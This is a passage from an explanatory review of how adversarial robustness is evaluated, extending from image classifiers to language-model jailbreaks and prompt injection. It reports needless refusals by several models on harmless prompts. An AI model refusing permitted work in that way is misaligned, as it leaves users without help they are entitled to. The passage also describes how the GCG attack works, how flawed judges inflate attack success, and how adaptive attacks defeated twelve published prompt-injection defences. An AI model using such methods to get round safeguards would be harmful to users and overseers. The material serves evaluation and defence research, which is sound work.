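| Opposite adversarial paths | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, in its developers' tests |
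| Diffusion purification | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | No | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Randomised smoothing | Yes | Yes, at test time | No | Yes | Yes, within the certified radius |

The four requirements describe how to measure a network and do not predict which defences will succeed. Adversarial training works despite failing two of them, while the anti-adversary layer meets all four and adds no robustness. A check should not change the network's weights, for example, but doing so is a reasonable way to build a defence. Adversarial training searches over inputs only to produce training examples.

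"Ensemble everything everywhere" gets a "yes" for outside information even though its network was first trained on ImageNet photographs. The photographs affected the weights, but the finished system does not access them. The opposite-path purifier gets a "no" because it is a second network trained on attack samples.

Some of the clean accuracy ratings rest on rough comparisons. Yeh and colleagues' undefended classifier had 95.16% clean accuracy, and a classifier of the same design had 90.71% with the purifier. The rating for diffusion purification relies on the 85.3% that Carlini and colleagues measured for Yoon and colleagues' system, about nine points below a typical undefended network. Zhang and colleagues measured 88.9% for "Ensemble everything everywhere" on CIFAR-10. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's larger models exceeded 90%, but undefended networks reach 95% or more.

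Diffusion purification is rated "partly" because it kept 33.7% accuracy under attack, when the classifier alone fell to 0%. Newer purifiers may do better, but adversarial training has reached more than twice that accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The two surviving defences have limits that the table does not show. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one threat model to another. Randomised smoothing is slow, and a change can typically be too large for it to certify against and still go unnoticed by people.

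## 2023 to 2026: whether the requirements carry over to language models

A language model reads text and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and often add filters. In a jailbreak, a user words a prohibited request so that the model answers it anyway. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's interests. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the prohibited answer or action.

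Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Harmful text has no formal definition, and nothing naturally limits what an attacker may write. Automated attacks are weak, so developers cannot train against the worst case. Scoring requires judgement, and companies change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Even the well-defined problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, so Rando and colleagues doubt that research on the less clearly defined problems of language models will make meaningful progress.

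### Searching over text

A tester can still hold a language model's weights fixed and vary its input, but must replace whole tokens. The gradient may poorly predict the effect of a replacement, so GCG, a widely used gradient attack from 2023, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlist and keeps the best replacement.

GCG is slow. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{89}$ strings of that length. There is also no formula for harm that the attack could maximise, so it usually raises the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to the request, although such a reply may contain nothing harmful.

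Most jailbreak research sets no perturbation budget because a prohibited answer is prohibited whatever the input, whereas the correct label for an image depends on the picture. The 2019 checklist's unbounded-attack test, in which any failed attack reveals a mistake in the evaluation, does not work for language models. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that even unbounded attacks on these models often fail without considerable human effort.

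Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring the attacker's computation instead. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within $\lambda$ steps, and $\bar C(\lambda)$ is the average number of arithmetic operations it uses per request, the cost of reaching a success rate $\tau$ is

$$C_\tau=\min_\lambda\big\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge\tau\big\}.$$

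For the open model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, reaching 50% took about 400 trillion operations with GCG, but only 23 trillion with ready-made templates. With 0.5 billion weights, GCG needed 20 trillion. Most of the 20-fold difference between the two model sizes arises because a model with 14 times as many weights takes about 14 times as many operations to run. Each step of the attack is not much less likely to succeed against the larger model.

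Researchers disagree about whether a defence is secure if attacks on it need a lot of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that increasing the computation needed could deter realistic attackers as effectively as lowering their success rate. Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. The attacks measured so far needed far less computation than that. Ten steps of GCG took about one to three minutes per request on a single processor. Counting operations also omits the time spent by human attackers, who often find better attacks than programs do.

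### Harm in place of a wrong class

Testers of language models have to judge whether a reply fulfils the prohibited request. They can't count every wrong reply as a successful attack, as they can with any wrong class from a classifier, because a reply can be mistaken or off-topic without being harmful.

Early tests counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a request for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warns parents about the danger, but such a test still counts the reply as a success.

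Most testers now use a second language model as the judge. For one attack, Davis and colleagues found that changing only the judge moved the reported success rate from 6% to 88%. They reduced this gap of 82 points to 12 by splitting the judgement into smaller steps:

1. A model sees only the reply and reconstructs the request that its content would answer, ignoring anything the reply merely repeats or refuses.
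2. A model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. A model compares the reconstruction with each decoy and chooses the one that matches the original request, or neither.
4. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

This method also had the lowest average error against human labels among those tested, but it misses some successful attacks. Davis and colleagues derive bounds on the true success rate $\varphi$ from $r$, the share of replies from which the method recovers the right request:

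$$\frac{r-\beta}{1-\beta}\le\varphi\le\frac{r}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest share of harmful replies that could hide the request, and $\beta$ is the largest share of other replies that could reveal it. With $r=30\%$, $\alpha=25\%$ and $\beta=2\%$, the true rate is between 28.6% and 40%. Estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires human labels, and both may change with the model and the attack.

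*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks. Another automated judge had already flagged every reply as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges did little better than chance. This selection made the cases harder than those in a typical test, but flagged replies determine the reported success rate.

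Attacks that generate many replies benefit most from false positives, which are harmless replies that a judge wrongly flags as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, an attacker who collects 1,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false positives. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. Keeping only the 41 behaviours that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%.

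The human labels also depend on the study's definition of harmful, which included any reply in which the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A tester interested in actual danger would count fewer successful attacks.

### What judges and filters may read

A judge that scores a test has the same role as the true labels of a test set, so using one does not break the rule against outside information. A problem arises when the defence contains a similar judge. The workshop version of *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, describes the extreme case, in which a defence rejects every reply its own judge considers unsafe. If the tester uses the same judge, the defence gets a perfect score however many harmful replies the judge misses.

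A filter in front of a language model resembles the auxiliary detectors once added to image classifiers. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how many refusals came from such a filter and how many from the model behind it. They put one text filter in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful prompts in each setting:

| What the filter read | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
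|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last setting cannot occur in a deployed system, because the filter would need access to what the attacker had hidden. It corresponds to purifying an image using its true label. This setting reduced the attack success rate from between 25% and 48% to 1%. For another defence, the largest measured benefit shrank from 63 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 3 when the defence was given only what an attacker would send. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the testing software, which has only one field for the prompt and so cannot separate the attacker's text from the original request.

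As with image classifiers, a defence for a language model can seem more robust than it is if the attacker isn't told how it works. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time with it.

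### Needless refusals as the cost of a defence

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is as useless as the classifier that labels every image "cat". Testers therefore need a counterpart to clean accuracy that covers both the share of harmless requests a model refuses and the quality of its answers. Answer quality is harder to measure because people use language models for so many tasks.

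In August 2026, Jordan sent public collections of prompts to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The first three collections in the table contain harmless prompts, many of which look harmful, and HarmBench contains harmful ones. The figures show refusals written by the model, except in the column for Opus 5's filter.

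| Prompts | Opus 5, filter | Opus 5, model | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4% | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 25.9% | 19.3% | 7.0% |
| FalseReject | 13.0% | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 36.7% | 27.1% | 15.2% |
| HarmBench | 34.6% | 59.7% | 98.4% | 71.2% | 94.2% | 91.6% | 82.2% |

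The choice of prompts affects the results as much as the choice of model. A developer who tested only on XSTest would conclude that needless refusals had almost disappeared. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter causes nearly three quarters of Opus 5's needless refusals, so a test of the model alone would miss most of them. Testing the model alone would also make Opus 5 look the least safe on HarmBench, although its filter and its own refusals together stop 94.3% of those prompts.

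A filter can have a low attack success rate and still block many harmless requests. The text filter in Zhang and colleagues' experiment blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were sent as plain text, but it also blocked 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen to be difficult and 13 of 100 ordinary ones.

### Twelve defences re-tested in 2025

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of known attacks or weak searches not designed for the defence. The new attacks repeatedly generated inputs, scored the results and improved the best inputs, using gradients, reinforcement learning or a search guided by a language model.

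| Approach | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Keeping part of the check secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested, and 95% |

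The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had held the success rate of fixed attacks to as little as 1%. Success rates cannot be compared between defences because the tests used different tasks and attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors do not explain the results.

They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded in every scenario. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image models, where automated attacks had long outperformed people and a test that used only programs could be convincing.

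A later re-test, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), had a different outcome. It examined Progent, which enforces rules on an AI agent's actions from outside the model. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The paper calls the contrast with earlier defences suggestive but not conclusive. Because the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, it was probably not close to the strongest possible. In one of the three applications, the attack failed even without a defence, so the result there provided no evidence about Progent.

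### The case for narrower problems, and the case against

Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems with clear answers. A benchmark could cover one kind of harm, starting with something easy to detect, such as whether a model writes a slur. Another could use a model trained to reveal a key only after a particular hidden input. The tester would then know that a successful attack exists and could check the result without a judge. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly planted adversarial examples in image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to use open models, fixed versions and shared leaderboards so that others can repeat their tests.

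Rando and colleagues likewise favour well-defined problems for research meant to advance scientific understanding, but they accept vaguer tests when the aim is to expose a real and immediate danger.

The best argument against narrowing the problem is that attackers will not keep to its limits. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker faces a whole system, including the model, filters and monitoring, and may find a weakness in how the parts interact. People have found that rewording a request can defeat a model's safeguards, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Similarly, image defences that resist small pixel changes can fail when the colours or the weather change. A benchmark may also become obsolete as models improve, and nobody can yet define the threats to future kinds of agents.

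These objections count against treating a good score on a narrow test as proof of safety, but a bad score is still just as informative. If a defence cannot stop a model from revealing a key, there is little reason to trust it to protect a less clearly defined secret. Schwinn and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to realistic testing, which would still be needed to look for unexpected attacks.

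A prompt injection test can be both realistic and easy to score. If the attacker wants an agent to forward a private email, for example, a program can check whether the agent forwarded it. But such a test is targeted. An agent that never forwards the email might still delete it, so the tester needs to list every action the agent must not take.

### A measurable version of each requirement

Two requirements carry over with little change. A defence should still get only the information it would have in use, and a check should still vary the input while the weights stay fixed. The other two need new definitions, because a language model has neither a list of wrong classes nor a single measure of accuracy.

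| Requirement | What changes for language models | A measurable version |
|---|---|---|
| No outside information | The rule stays the same, but scoring may need a judge | Record what each part of the system reads, and use a judge that is independent of the defence and checked against human labels |
| Input as the variable | The weights stay fixed, but a norm no longer limits the attack | Report success against computation and human time, for a fixed version of the system |
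| No loss of clean accuracy | Needs a new definition | Report needless refusals on several sets of harmless prompts, along with scores on ordinary tasks |
| Match with untargeted attacks | Needs a new definition | List the prohibited outcomes, and count an attack as successful if it causes any of them |

As with images, a tester should count a system as robust in a scenario only if every attack on it failed, including attacks by people.
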